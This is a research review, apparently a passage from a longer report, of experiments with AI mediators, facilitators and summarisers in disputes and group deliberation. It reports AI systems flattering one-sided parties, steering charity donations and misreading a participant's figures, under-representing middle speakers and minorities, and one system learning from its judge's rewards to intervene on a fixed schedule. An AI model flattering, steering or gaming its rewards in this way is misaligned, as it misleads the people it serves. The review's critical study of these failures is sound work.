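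*Habermolt*, a public platform that its developers described in May 2026, uses such representatives. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and joins discussions on a schedule, often without the user's knowledge. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank each other's proposals, and the platform picks a winner using the Schulze method. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action that seems most likely to have misrepresented them. When the developers described the platform, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

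The agents' opinions resembled each other more than they should have. The developers measured the similarity of opinions within each discussion on a scale where 1 means practically the same. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran on their own systems were just as alike.

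Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave them may have differed from the rest, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that the agents were partly expressing the habits of language models instead of their users' views. Any agreement among them would then be misleading, since 36 agents that open with the same words because of how developers train language models are closer to one opinion than to 36.

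The voting has a similar weakness, because a statement could win partly on votes that no person or agent has cast. When someone proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent reviews it. This keeps the result up to date and is not meant to favour any side.

In the developers' comparison of ten ways of producing a group statement, no method was both the most representative and the most actionable, and among the top methods, the more representative ones were less actionable. This is consistent with the worry that making a statement broadly appealing makes it less substantive. But the comparison covered only ten discussions, and the judges were two language models, so it would be worth repeating with human judges.

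Another response is to score statements on more than endorsement. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a formula that he has not yet tested:

*score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure*

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of similar opinions, and diversity does the same for minority clusters only. Erasure is a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. The organisers and participants would agree on limits for the four weights before the discussion starts. Each statement would need a line identifying any unresolved conflict of values, and participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them.

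In his example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design". One of the 12 objects that this leaves out their demand for vehicles that wheelchair users can board. The system offers three new wordings, and the participant picks one. The example shows how bland wording can hide a loss of faithfulness, because a reader who had not seen the original request would think the draft had covered it.

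The formula depends on a computer's ability to tell whether two passages match. Zaghouani uses text embeddings for this, which can rate two sentences as similar because they share a topic, even if they contradict each other. "Footfall fell by 30%" and "Footfall fell by 5%" would probably score as close matches, so a draft containing only the shopkeeper's figure might appear to cover the cycling group's opinion too. The right to challenge a clause would help here, since the cycling group would notice the omission at once. None of the four terms measures whether a statement is true, so the counter's 12% would raise the score only if some participants had already mentioned it or were willing to endorse it.

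## Experiments with AI mediators in live disputes and discussions

People can rate or criticise a draft group statement, but in a live conversation they can also argue with the mediator, ignore it or walk out. In 2026, three research teams recorded how often people agreed when an AI joined their talks, and none found a clear increase. The AI did change the tone of conversations, the terms people considered and, in one experiment, how much money went to a particular charity.

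### Effects on agreement

In Hale and Gratch's staged dispute over a basketball jersey, 164 people played the seller. A language model always played the buyer, but the sellers learned this only afterwards. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator, and some had none. The human mediators were crowdworkers, not professionals. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

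| Mediator | Disputes | Walk-aways | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

Differences at least this large would appear about half the time even if the mediator had no effect (p = 0.53). With so few disputes, the AI's true effect could plausibly be anything from 25 points fewer impasses than with no mediator to 11 points more. Detecting a true seven-point difference would take roughly 800 disputes per group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the AI helped people settle, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit either.

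About half of these disputes ended in impasse, compared with about one in five in an earlier collection based on the same scenario. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer partly to produce angry exchanges that would need a mediator. A human buyer might have been quicker to accept a mediator's suggestion or to take offence at it.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied a much friendlier task. They asked 879 people, in groups of three, to help divide a real $7,200 donation among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately split a budget between three of the charities, chatted for five minutes and then privately split it again. The researchers scored each group's consensus, with 100 meaning that all three people chose the same split and 25 meaning that they agreed no more than chance would predict. Groups with higher scores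 had more say in where the money went.

In the larger of their two studies, 225 groups each did one round of discussion without help and two with different AI facilitators, which guide a discussion rather than settle a dispute. One facilitator summarised what people had said. The other watched for problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing quickly without giving reasons. Discussion raised the consensus score by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising one and 26.4 with the problem-spotting one. Neither facilitator's result differed significantly from the result without one.

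There was little room for improvement because the median score after an unassisted discussion was already 100, so at least half of those discussions ended in exact agreement. The participants were strangers in groups of three, giving away someone else's money, and had few reasons to hold out. Those who said the outcome mattered to them were less likely to prefer having no facilitator, which hints that facilitation might be more useful when people have a real stake.

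In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better facilitator by having a language model write its own rules. Groups of three did three tasks. In the first, they discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, without having to agree. In the second, they had to choose one charity unanimously. In the third, they negotiated over up to $10 under rules that gave some members more bargaining power than others.

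The researchers first ran 144 groups with AI facilitators that followed instructions written by experts. They then gave a model most of these conversations, along with the participants' ratings and comments and the results of each task, and used it to write a playbook of rules. The final version had 53 rules. Another 154 groups did the same tasks with a facilitator that followed the playbook.

Agreement fell slightly. The share of groups that chose a charity unanimously fell from 88.2% to 83.8%, and the share that made a deal in the negotiation fell from 90.3% to 89.6%. Among groups that made a deal, the share whose amounts added up to the money available fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. None of these changes is statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the playbook preserved the outcomes, but that is too strong, because the true fall in unanimity could plausibly be as large as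 12 points.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited the two sets of groups separately, and the second set was less enthusiastic about AI facilitation before it began. Every group had a facilitator, so the results can't show whether either kind helped people agree.

### Trades and joint gains

A mediator could improve deals without making them more common. To measure this, Hale and Gratch asked each seller to divide 100 points among four goals: avoiding a refund, getting the buyer's hostile review removed, keeping their own review of the buyer, and receiving an apology. The AI buyer had fixed points for its side of the same issues. A party's score for a deal is:

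*score = sum over the issues of (points for the issue × level achieved)*

The level is 1 for the party's best result on an issue, 0 for its worst and 0.5 for a partial refund. The joint points are the sum of the two parties' scores. The average seller gave 38.9 points to avoiding a refund, 30.3 to removing the buyer's review, 15.7 to keeping their own review and 15.1 to an apology. The buyer gave 57 points to the refund, 16 to removing the seller's review, 14 to keeping its own review and 13 to an apology. Here is how two possible deals would score for a seller with the average preferences.

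| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, both reviews removed, both apologise | 86.0 | 45.4 | 131.4 |
| No refund, both reviews stay, no apologies | 14.0 | 54.6 | 68.6 |

The first deal nearly doubles the joint points, but the seller does better under the second. A mediator who aims for the highest total would push the seller towards a refund. Joint gains are a more demanding target than agreement alone, but aiming for them can favor one party over the other.

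The potential for trades varies between disputes. Hale and Gratch measured it as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' points, a standard measure of how alike two lists of numbers are, so it is 0 if both sides care about the issues in the same proportions. It is 0.08 for a seller with average preferences and about 0.77 for a seller who puts all 100 points on getting the buyer's review removed.

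As this potential rose, joint points increased in disputes with an AI mediator relative to those with a human mediator, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The same pattern was significant for the seller's points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). This evidence is weak, and it is harder to interpret because a walk-away counted as zero, so the average reflects both how often people settled and how good their deals were. If every deal were worth 120 joint points, AI-mediated disputes would average 63 points and human-mediated ones 50, because more of the AI-mediated disputes ended in a deal. The AI may have found better trades, or it may only have kept more people from leaving when a good trade was available.

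The analysis also left out disputes without a mediator. Even if the AI did beat untrained people at finding joint gains, the parties might have done as well on their own.

The evidence that the AI proposed more trades is much stronger. Mediators could speak after every message from a party, and the AI suggested a trade at 38% of these opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, the AI suggested either a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it and both sides updated their reviews. One human mediator told the parties only that both would "have to make some compromises". The researchers used a language model to classify the messages, and it counted this as a trade suggestion too, so the gap in concrete proposals is probably even wider.

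The human mediators could see the same preferences as the AI and earned more for a deal that used them well. In one dispute, the mediator asked whether the seller would give a refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and both sides were willing. The talks then collapsed after the buyer refused to apologise. An apology was worth the fewest points to the buyer and to the average seller, so a mediator who had checked the preferences might have suggested leaving it out.

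Hale and Gratch note that an AI that so readily proposes solutions fits evaluative mediation better than facilitative mediation. The mediator knew how each side had divided its points, and everyone shared one chat, so its proposals could also reveal one side's priorities to the other. If the mediator suggests that the seller give a refund in return for the removal of a review, the buyer learns that the review matters to the seller. In a real dispute, a party who expected this might hide its priorities, as Stulberg feared, and the mediator would then have less information.

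### Calmer conversations

The AI mediator also seems to have calmed the sellers. A language model scored the emotion in each message from 0 to 1. On average, the seller's negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before a message from the AI mediator to 0.18 just after it. Hale and Gratch found no significant fall after messages from human mediators, or in disputes without a mediator at the moments when the AI would have stepped in. The disputes without a mediator are a useful check because anger often fades after a peak even when no one intervenes.

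The emotion scores are only partly reliable. When the researchers had people rate 50 of the sellers' messages, the model's anger scores matched the human ratings moderately well (a correlation of 0.58). Its scores for sadness and fear hardly matched them (0.10 and 0.03), yet the measure of negative emotion combines all three. The effect on anger alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

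Liu and colleagues reduced friction by having the AI speak less. Participants had complained that the facilitator with expert instructions was rushed and pushy. The facilitator with the playbook spoke 25% less often and used 29% fewer words. The conversations were already calm, and average ratings of "friction and anger" fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale. People also felt slightly more comfortable speaking up.

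Despite this, participants rated the quieter facilitator 0.30 points lower for making the discussion productive, and a gap of about 0.2 points remained after the researchers adjusted for prior attitudes to AI. Among participants who were initially keen on AI facilitation, those who ended up disappointed had typically heard less from the facilitator than those who were satisfied. An AI trained only on ratings of its own usefulness might therefore learn to talk more, even if the group would do better with fewer interruptions.

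Neither study found that calmer people agreed significantly more often. Hale and Gratch suggest that calming people helps them find joint gains, but acknowledge that their experiment does not establish this. The AI mediator proposed more trades and asked more questions than the human mediators did, so the effects of the trades and the questions are hard to separate.

### Affirmation when preparing one party

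A mediator can calm people by agreeing with them, but this is risky when it is preparing one side in private. In the roommate experiment by Bergen and Kraus, the AI affirmed students about twice as often as professional mediators did. Its instructions encouraged this somewhat, since they told it to end each session by affirming progress and offering reassurance.

The critic, the module that checked each reply, rejected only 2.6% of replies, even though its criteria already included challenging the student and not being purely validating. Bergen and Kraus conclude that checking messages one at a time misses the cumulative pattern. Encouragement may be reasonable in a single reply but leave someone overconfident when it appears in every third one.

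The paper calls the effect on students entrenchment, because the disputed issues came to matter slightly more to students who had talked to the AI and less to those who had talked to a human. It gives no significance test for this difference, and students can care more about an issue and still be willing to compromise on it. A student who realises that quiet hours matter most might also become more willing to give way on guests, which would make a trade easier. But the AI group's ratings rose or held steady on all three issues, which looks more like general hardening than a clearer sense of priorities.

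With the rewritten prompts, affirmation fell by more than half and the critic rejected 22.2% of drafts. Bergen and Kraus did not report whether the hardening fell as well. Their results cover confidence, trust and similar feelings, but not how important the students considered each issue. The experiment therefore shows that new instructions can reduce flattery, but it does not show that less flattery makes people more flexible.

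Even if those ratings had fallen, the cause would have been unclear, because the new prompts changed more than the amount of praise. They had the AI ask what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently. They also added reality testing, which had students consider how likely their plan was to succeed and what they would do if it failed. These techniques might loosen fixed positions even in a conversation full of praise.

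Students' confidence in negotiating rose significantly with the tougher version, from 3.68 to 4.41 on a five-point scale. The rise with the original version was smaller and not significant. Trust in the mediator rose significantly with the original version (from 2.80 to 3.47) but not with the tougher one (from 3.00 to 3.41). Bergen and Kraus suggest that people who are used to flattering chatbots may find a less flattering one jarring. With only about 20 students in each group, the difference in trust could also be due to chance.

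The AI estimated what students cared about more accurately than the human mediators did, which is close to a measure of faithfulness. But a mediator can understand someone's view and still distort it when passing it on, and the researchers did not test whether the system's summaries for human mediators were faithful.

### Steering without more agreement

The facilitators in the charity experiment did not significantly change how much people agreed, but they did change what people agreed on, an effect that consensus scores alone would miss. On average, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, than they did without a facilitator. Neither facilitator was told to favour any charity, and the summarising one was told not to suggest amounts.

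Parisi and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, meaning they had not set out to test it. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 possible differences, so chance could easily have produced one or two that looked significant. However, the two for the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001) would survive a standard correction for 18 tests. A more serious concern is that three people who have just talked to each other tend to choose similar splits, so the researchers' test would overstate the certainty of the result unless they applied it to group averages.

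Parisi and colleagues use the transcripts to suggest how the steering happened. Facilitators often repeated the splits that people had proposed, which could make an unusual proposal seem more legitimate. In one discussion, three people had to divide money between two animal charities and a charity that houses orphans. One began by giving the orphans 20% and another by giving them nothing. The facilitator mentioned giving the orphans 0% in each of its next five messages, although in two of them it also asked whether anyone wanted to keep something for that charity. The first person moved from 20% to zero, and the group agreed on zero. All three had said they preferred animals, so they might have reached the same decision without the facilitator.

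Repetition alone doesn't explain why one charity consistently lost money. If a facilitator amplified whatever unusual figures came up, it would raise a charity's share in some groups and lower it in others, and much of the effect would cancel out. A consistent loss requires a bias in one direction. For example, people who wanted to give the women's charity little may have been more likely to state an exact figure, which the facilitator could then repeat.

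Another transcript shows a facilitator steering a group by misreading a participant's view. The participant wanted 20% for a rainforest charity and 40% each for a children's charity and aid to Sudan, and later wrote "40-40-20", then added that the 20 was for the rainforest. When the facilitator averaged the group's proposals, it counted this one as 40% for the rainforest and 20% for Sudan. Its suggested compromise therefore gave the rainforest 21% instead of 14%, and Sudan 45% instead of 52%. Time ran out before anyone objected. If all three participants had adopted the mistaken figures, the group would have received a perfect consensus score.

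The playbook that Liu and colleagues' system wrote for itself forbids the facilitator to offer numerical examples, because these can anchor a group's decision. This rule might reduce steering on amounts of money, but the researchers did not test whether it does. In the policy discussions, participants' opinions shifted towards the proposal by an average of 0.15 points on a five-point scale under both the expert instructions and the playbook. The study had no groups without a facilitator, so it is impossible to say how much of that shift came from the AI rather than the other participants.

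### Feeling included and taking part equally

Most participants in the charity experiment preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues counted about 200 comments of this kind. But the facilitators did not make participation more equal. The variance in the number of messages each group member sent was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the problem-spotting one.

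The AI facilitators added a lot of text, but participants did not send more messages. The three participants together sent an average of 15 messages per discussion without a facilitator and 14 with one. The summarising facilitator wrote 186 words per discussion, compared with 128 for the three people combined. In the smaller study, which compared commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words in five minutes, roughly five times as many as the participants. People still preferred them to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much.

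Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which fits the participants' comments better than their ratings. People who liked the facilitator gave inclusion as a reason. But when participants rated how heard and understood they had felt, straight after each discussion, the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind, so facilitation did not make people feel more included on average. The researchers also write that participants trusted the process more when the AI took part, but none of their rating questions was about trust.

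Counting messages is a crude test of equality, because someone who speaks once may change the whole decision, and a facilitator that repeats a quiet member's point can give that person more influence without changing the count. A better test would compare the group's final split with the private splits that participants made before each discussion. If the final split moved mostly towards those of the members who wrote the most, the facilitator was failing to protect the quieter ones. Making this comparison with and without a facilitator would show whether the AI favours the more active party.

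Liu and colleagues instead looked at whether members of the same group had similar experiences. With the playbook, ratings of safety, comfort and friction varied less within groups, which the researchers interpret as greater fairness. A simpler explanation for at least some of the change is that when average friction falls from 1.60 to 1.42 on a scale that starts at 1, most people are near the bottom and have less room to differ. The researchers use the same argument to explain why ratings of the facilitator became more varied when the average rating fell. Similar ratings also don't establish that a group was fair, because three people can feel equally comfortable while one of them makes all the decisions.

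### What the experiments rewarded

The four research teams used different criteria to pay participants or judge their systems, and none scored whether the AI's claims about the world were true.

| Study | What earned money or a better score | Closest check on accuracy or faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Hale and Gratch | Making a deal, with more for joint gains | None |
| Bergen and Kraus | Confidence, trust and less affirmation | Estimates of a user's views against the user's own answers |
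| Parisi and colleagues | Similar splits within a group | None scored, though the researchers read transcripts for steering |
| Liu and colleagues | Good ratings from participants, agreement and the approval of an AI judge | A penalty for misdescribing the discussion, and a check that deals added up |

The charity discussions included many factual claims worth checking. In the conversation about animals and orphans, one participant argued that many other organisations already helped orphans. The facilitator replied that this point reinforced the case for animals, without asking whether it was true or whether animal charities were worse off. It had instructions to help the group agree on exact percentages, and it followed them.

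Liu and colleagues came closest to rewarding accuracy. Their AI judge compared two possible moves by the facilitator at the same point in a conversation and chose the better one. A message that was wrong about who was present, what someone had said or what the group had agreed could score no more than 2 out of 5 for content. This rule protects faithfulness to the conversation, but it doesn't cover false statements about facial recognition or health insurance, and the judge could check those only against the task instructions and the conversation. Under the playbook, the facilitator is meant to supply neutral background when a group lacks facts, but nobody scored whether that background was correct.

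An early version of the judge agreed poorly with human annotators (0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the system learned from its rewards to step in after a fixed number of messages, which no annotator had endorsed. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions and raised agreement to 0.70. They seem to have used the same 50 moments to guide the rewrite and to measure the improvement, so agreement on other moments may be lower.

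It is also unclear whether learning from participants' feedback is what reduced the friction. The researchers compared the full method with a version that learned only from the judge, and the full method did just 0.6 percentage points better, which could easily be chance. The test favoured the judge-only version, though, because the same judge decided which version was better.

The facilitator's silence may have let more arithmetic mistakes into the final deals. Some groups in the negotiation agreed on amounts that added up to less than the money available, such as a $10 pot divided into shares worth $9. This happened in 3 of 130 deals with the expert instructions and 12 of 138 with the playbook. The increase is not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, but the researchers note that it fits the facilitator's restraint, since catching such mistakes means speaking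 up. Under the playbook, the facilitator was supposed to check every agreement for errors and correct them at once, but it rarely did.

Other rules discourage challenge more directly. Under the playbook, the facilitator should not look for hidden disagreement when a group agrees quickly, freely and enthusiastically, because people see this as stirring up conflict. It should question an early agreement that nobody has given reasons for, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitator sometimes accepts a quick consensus that their judge would have probed. On the shopping street, a facilitator following these rules might well stay silent while the shopkeeper and the cycling group cheerfully settled on 17.5%.

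## Tests of whose words and interests AI output favours

Suppose the cycling group sends an AI mediator ten pages, the shopkeeper sends two lines, and the mediator's proposal favours the cycling group. This may be because the group wrote more, or because it wrote first and the model gave most weight to the start of the transcript. The mediator may also have favoured the more common view on the street, with the shopkeeper in the minority. Or it may have received only the group's account of the quarrel. Each cause needs a different remedy. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from outside mediation.

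### Volume of text

The experiments with live mediators, and the tests of AI summaries and simulated disputes described below, do not show whether an AI mediator gives more to the party who writes more. None of them tested this directly by holding the merits of a dispute fixed and varying only the number or length of one party's messages.

Such a test would have to separate the effect of a submission's length from the effect of the information in it. If the ten pages contain accident records that the shopkeeper's two lines lack, the mediator ought to rely on them more. It would be biased if the pages made one point ten times and the repetition changed its proposal.

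The closest evidence is from *AMEL* (2026), which tests whether earlier turns in a conversation sway a model's later judgments. Two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, reviewed computer code after conversations that leaned towards "no". The bias score was −0.32 after five turns that leaned this way and only slightly stronger, at −0.39, after fifty. Five such turns mixed with 45 balanced ones had much the same effect, whether they came at the start, at the end or spread throughout.

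If a mediator behaved like this, the shopkeeper's first few messages would count and the rest would add little, whereas averaging by message would give weight to every repetition. But code review has no opposing parties, and the other turns in these conversations were balanced. In a dispute, the cycling group would be arguing against the shopkeeper.

### Position in the transcript

Researchers know more about position. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarise 50 European Parliament debates, containing 1,242 speeches, to test how well each summary represented each speaker. Ordinary measures of summary quality can miss this.

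In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls it a waste of money, and Ringo would prefer pastries. A common similarity score gives 0.72 to a summary that swaps John's and Paul's opinions, but only 0.62 to a correct paraphrase. Cunningham and colleagues instead had another model reconstruct each person's contribution from the summary alone, and compared each reconstruction with the original speech. This method ranks the two correctly, giving the paraphrase 0.56 and the swapped version 0.50, but the margin is so narrow that the score is only a rough guide to faithfulness.

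The table shows scores for the first, middle and last speakers in a debate, taken from curves the researchers fitted to their results. In the two-stage method, the model first summarises each speech separately and groups the material into issues, positions, arguments and proposals, then writes the final summary.

| Model | Ordinary summary (first / middle / last) | Two-stage summary (first / middle / last) |
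|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

Under the ordinary method, Claude Sonnet 4 represented the first speaker far better than the middle one. The two smallest models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, represented the last speaker best and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 had the best scores and a much weaker order effect than the Claude models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

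Cunningham and colleagues tried to reduce the order bias by instructing models to give equal attention to all speakers, but this had no significant effect on the bias of any model. GPT-5's scores were lower throughout the debate with the instruction, and the middle speaker's score fell from 0.42 to 0.28. The model may have mentioned more people but conveyed less of what each had said.

The two-stage method reduced the bias in every model, though some of the reduction came from representing the first speaker worse. With Claude Haiku 4.5, representation of the first speaker fell by 0.09, while that of the middle speaker rose by only 0.03. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much one values equal treatment over the total amount of information preserved.

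Parliaments do not assign speaking slots at random, and the member responsible for a report often opens the debate. A good summary might reasonably give that speech more space. The analysis of speaking order did not adjust for the length of speeches either. But in the same debates, the Claude models favoured early speakers and the two smallest models favoured late ones, so at least some of the bias must come from the models.

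Position may matter less when people submit short comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined summaries of up to 1,000 public comments by GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B, and found no consistent link between a comment's place in the list and how well the summary represented it. In a list that long, many comments make similar points, so a summary that draws on one near the top can also represent one in the middle.

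A long mediation session is more like the parliamentary debates, because it matters who said what. However, each party speaks many times, so a summary is more likely to leave out a particular point than a whole party. If the shopkeeper offers to accept loading from ten to noon halfway through the session, and nobody repeats the offer, the mediator's summary might omit the one concession that could settle the dispute.

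### Minority views

The same study of public comments measured how well summaries represent minority views. Three hundred Americans answered each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance, and 18 language models summarised their answers. The researchers then used a smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, to score from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

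The researchers used text embeddings to pick out the opinions most unlike the others. Summaries represented these opinions worse than the rest by an average of 0.036, compared with 0.001 when the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random. The gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, so choosing a different model would make little difference.

The gap is consistent but small, at about 0.3 points on the five-point scale that people used, given how the researchers converted the ratings. For two of the questions, the researchers also asked 1,000 new people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes fared worse by up to 0.08 on the question about tariffs, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and by about 0.02 on the question about how AI had changed their lives.

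These two definitions of a minority picked out almost entirely different people. One person used AI to help brew kombucha, which was unusual, but did not claim to hold a minority view. Another felt alone in using AI to talk about trauma, though many others also described using it for support.

Neither definition identifies the smaller side of a two-sided dispute. On tariffs, the researchers looked for unusual opinions separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided. The results therefore do not show that a side with 30% of the participants gets less than 30% of the summary. In the Habermas Machine experiments, minorities had more than their share of influence over the text after they criticised a draft, but participants did not criticise drafts of these summaries.

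The scoring model is another weakness, since its representativeness scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.5). It might also give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. Scoring the same opinions against summaries by careful human writers would show how much of the gap is due to the AI. Some omissions are also sensible. A summary of 300 comments can leave out a remark about kombucha, but it should include the only comment pointing out that the cycle lane blocks a wheelchair ramp.

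Political and language groups can also fare differently. In the parliamentary debates, the Claude models' summaries included more of what left-of-centre parties had said. The difference came mostly from omissions rather than false statements about the speeches. Phi-4 showed a similar lean only with the hierarchical methods, because its ordinary summaries left out too many speakers for any party difference to be visible.

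Speakers of less widely used languages also did worse, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues say their similarity measure is less reliable for these languages, so some of that gap may not be real. The two-stage method did not remove the party or language gaps, which suggests that spreading a model's attention evenly is not enough to make its summaries fair.

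### Hearing only one side

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, it gets only one party's account, as a mediator does in caucus. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 such accounts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had blamed the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

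Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found an average of 42% across eight models in *Social Sycophancy*, with a range of 18% to 65%. The forum's readers are an imperfect standard because they too heard only one side. But people usually describe their own behaviour favourably, so a verdict against them based on their own account deserves some weight.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments to test how this flattery affects people. Each compared an AI that affirmed the participant's behaviour with one that did not. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read the AI's reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat.

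| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, in live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repair meant steps such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The effect was smallest, at about half a point on a seven-point scale, for real conflicts, which are the most relevant to mediation. The researchers measured what people said they were willing to do but did not check whether they did it. Every participant talked to an AI or read a reply, so the difference could be partly due to the more critical AI making people more willing to apologise.

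Participants trusted the flattering AI more and rated its replies as better. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed the effect, but it was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective. This is a particular concern for mediators, because parties expect them to be impartial and may take their praise as a verdict.

A flattering adviser may also narrow what people think about. In an exploratory analysis in the preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. In a caucus, describing the other side's view is a large part of the mediator's job.

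A clearer test of bias is to tell a model the same conflict from each side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) did this with 1,000 conflicts from the forum. In one, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asks about her "much-needed night" out with colleagues. The model could reply only that the person asking was or was not in the wrong.

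DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both people in 43% of pairs through the consumer app and in 82.3% through the developer programming interface. *When the market asks no price* cites a figure of 48% for language models from a later version of the research by Cheng, Yu and colleagues. The forced choice may inflate these figures, because a model that judged nobody to have behaved badly would have to clear both people.

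Klem and Peters also tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for other kinds of flattery, such as softening criticism. The consumer apps were generally more flattering than the programming interfaces, with the odds of flattery up to 7.6 times as high. A company that builds a mediator on one of these models therefore can't rely on tests of the consumer app, and tests through the programming interface may understate the flattery people get when they consult a chatbot on their own.

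If an AI mediator privately told the shopkeeper he was right and told the cycling group the same, it would favour neither, but both might return to the joint session less willing to give way. If only the shopkeeper had consulted it, only he would arrive more confident in his case. These experiments do not show whether the mediator would then propose terms that suited him better.

Instructions seem to reduce flattery more than order bias, though not reliably. Bergen and Kraus more than halved their mediator's affirmations by rewriting its prompts. But Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that some kinds of social sycophancy persisted despite new prompts and further training. They also found that the human preference data used to train models tends to reward such sycophancy. A developer could at least run the two-sided test on a mediator before release, and have it withhold judgment until it has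 heard from both parties.

### Simulated disputes

Researchers can also test whether arguing harder gets a party a better result by having language models play both the mediator and the parties. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AgentMediation, built from 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. A mediation succeeds if every party accepts the final proposal. The researchers can tell a party to collaborate, for example, or to compete, which means putting its own interests first and often trying to dominate.

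They also rewrote disputes to add a cause, such as a conflict over scarce resources. The table shows success rates for 100 disputes in which all parties had the same instructions.

| Instructions to the parties | Original dispute | With resource conflict added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 55% |
| Collaborate | 98% | 90% |
| Compete | 8% | 1% |

When resource conflict and competitive instructions were combined, the 1% success rate was about what one would expect if the two causes acted independently, although Chen and colleagues describe the fall from 55% to 1% as a nonlinear interaction. Competitive instructions alone cut success from 92% to 8%. Resource conflict alone cut the odds of success to about a tenth, from 92:8 to 55:45. Cutting the odds of 8:92 by the same factor gives a success rate of 0.9%.

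Chen and colleagues also gave competitive instructions to only one party, which is closer to testing whether arguing harder benefits that party. Across the 330 disputes, the success rate fell from 82% to 29%. If failing to settle is worth nothing to the competitive party, its remaining deals would have to be worth about 2.8 times as much on average for it to do as well as before. The researchers did not measure which party the terms favoured, so their results can't show whether the deals were worth that much more.

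Their results give a reason for caution about judging mediators by agreement. When all parties were told to put the others' interests first, 97% of mediations succeeded, almost the same rate as when the parties collaborated, but they were less satisfied (53 against 61 out of 100). The researchers call this surface-level consensus.

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests AI mediators on six exercises from Harvard's negotiation training. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties and GPT-4.1 played the mediator. GPT-4.1 also scored how closely the parties agreed as the talks went on. One version of the mediator had only simple instructions, while a more elaborate version looked for problems such as misunderstandings and anger and chose a strategy to deal with them.

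When the parties were competitive, agreement rose by 6.8 percentage points without a mediator, 7.0 with the simple mediator and 10.7 with the elaborate one. When they tended to avoid conflict, it rose by 17.5 points without a mediator, but by 14.3 with the simple one and 13.3 with the elaborate one. When the parties had no assigned style, a mediator made almost no difference. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations, and the researchers give no margins of error, so the benefit with competitive parties could be partly due to chance.

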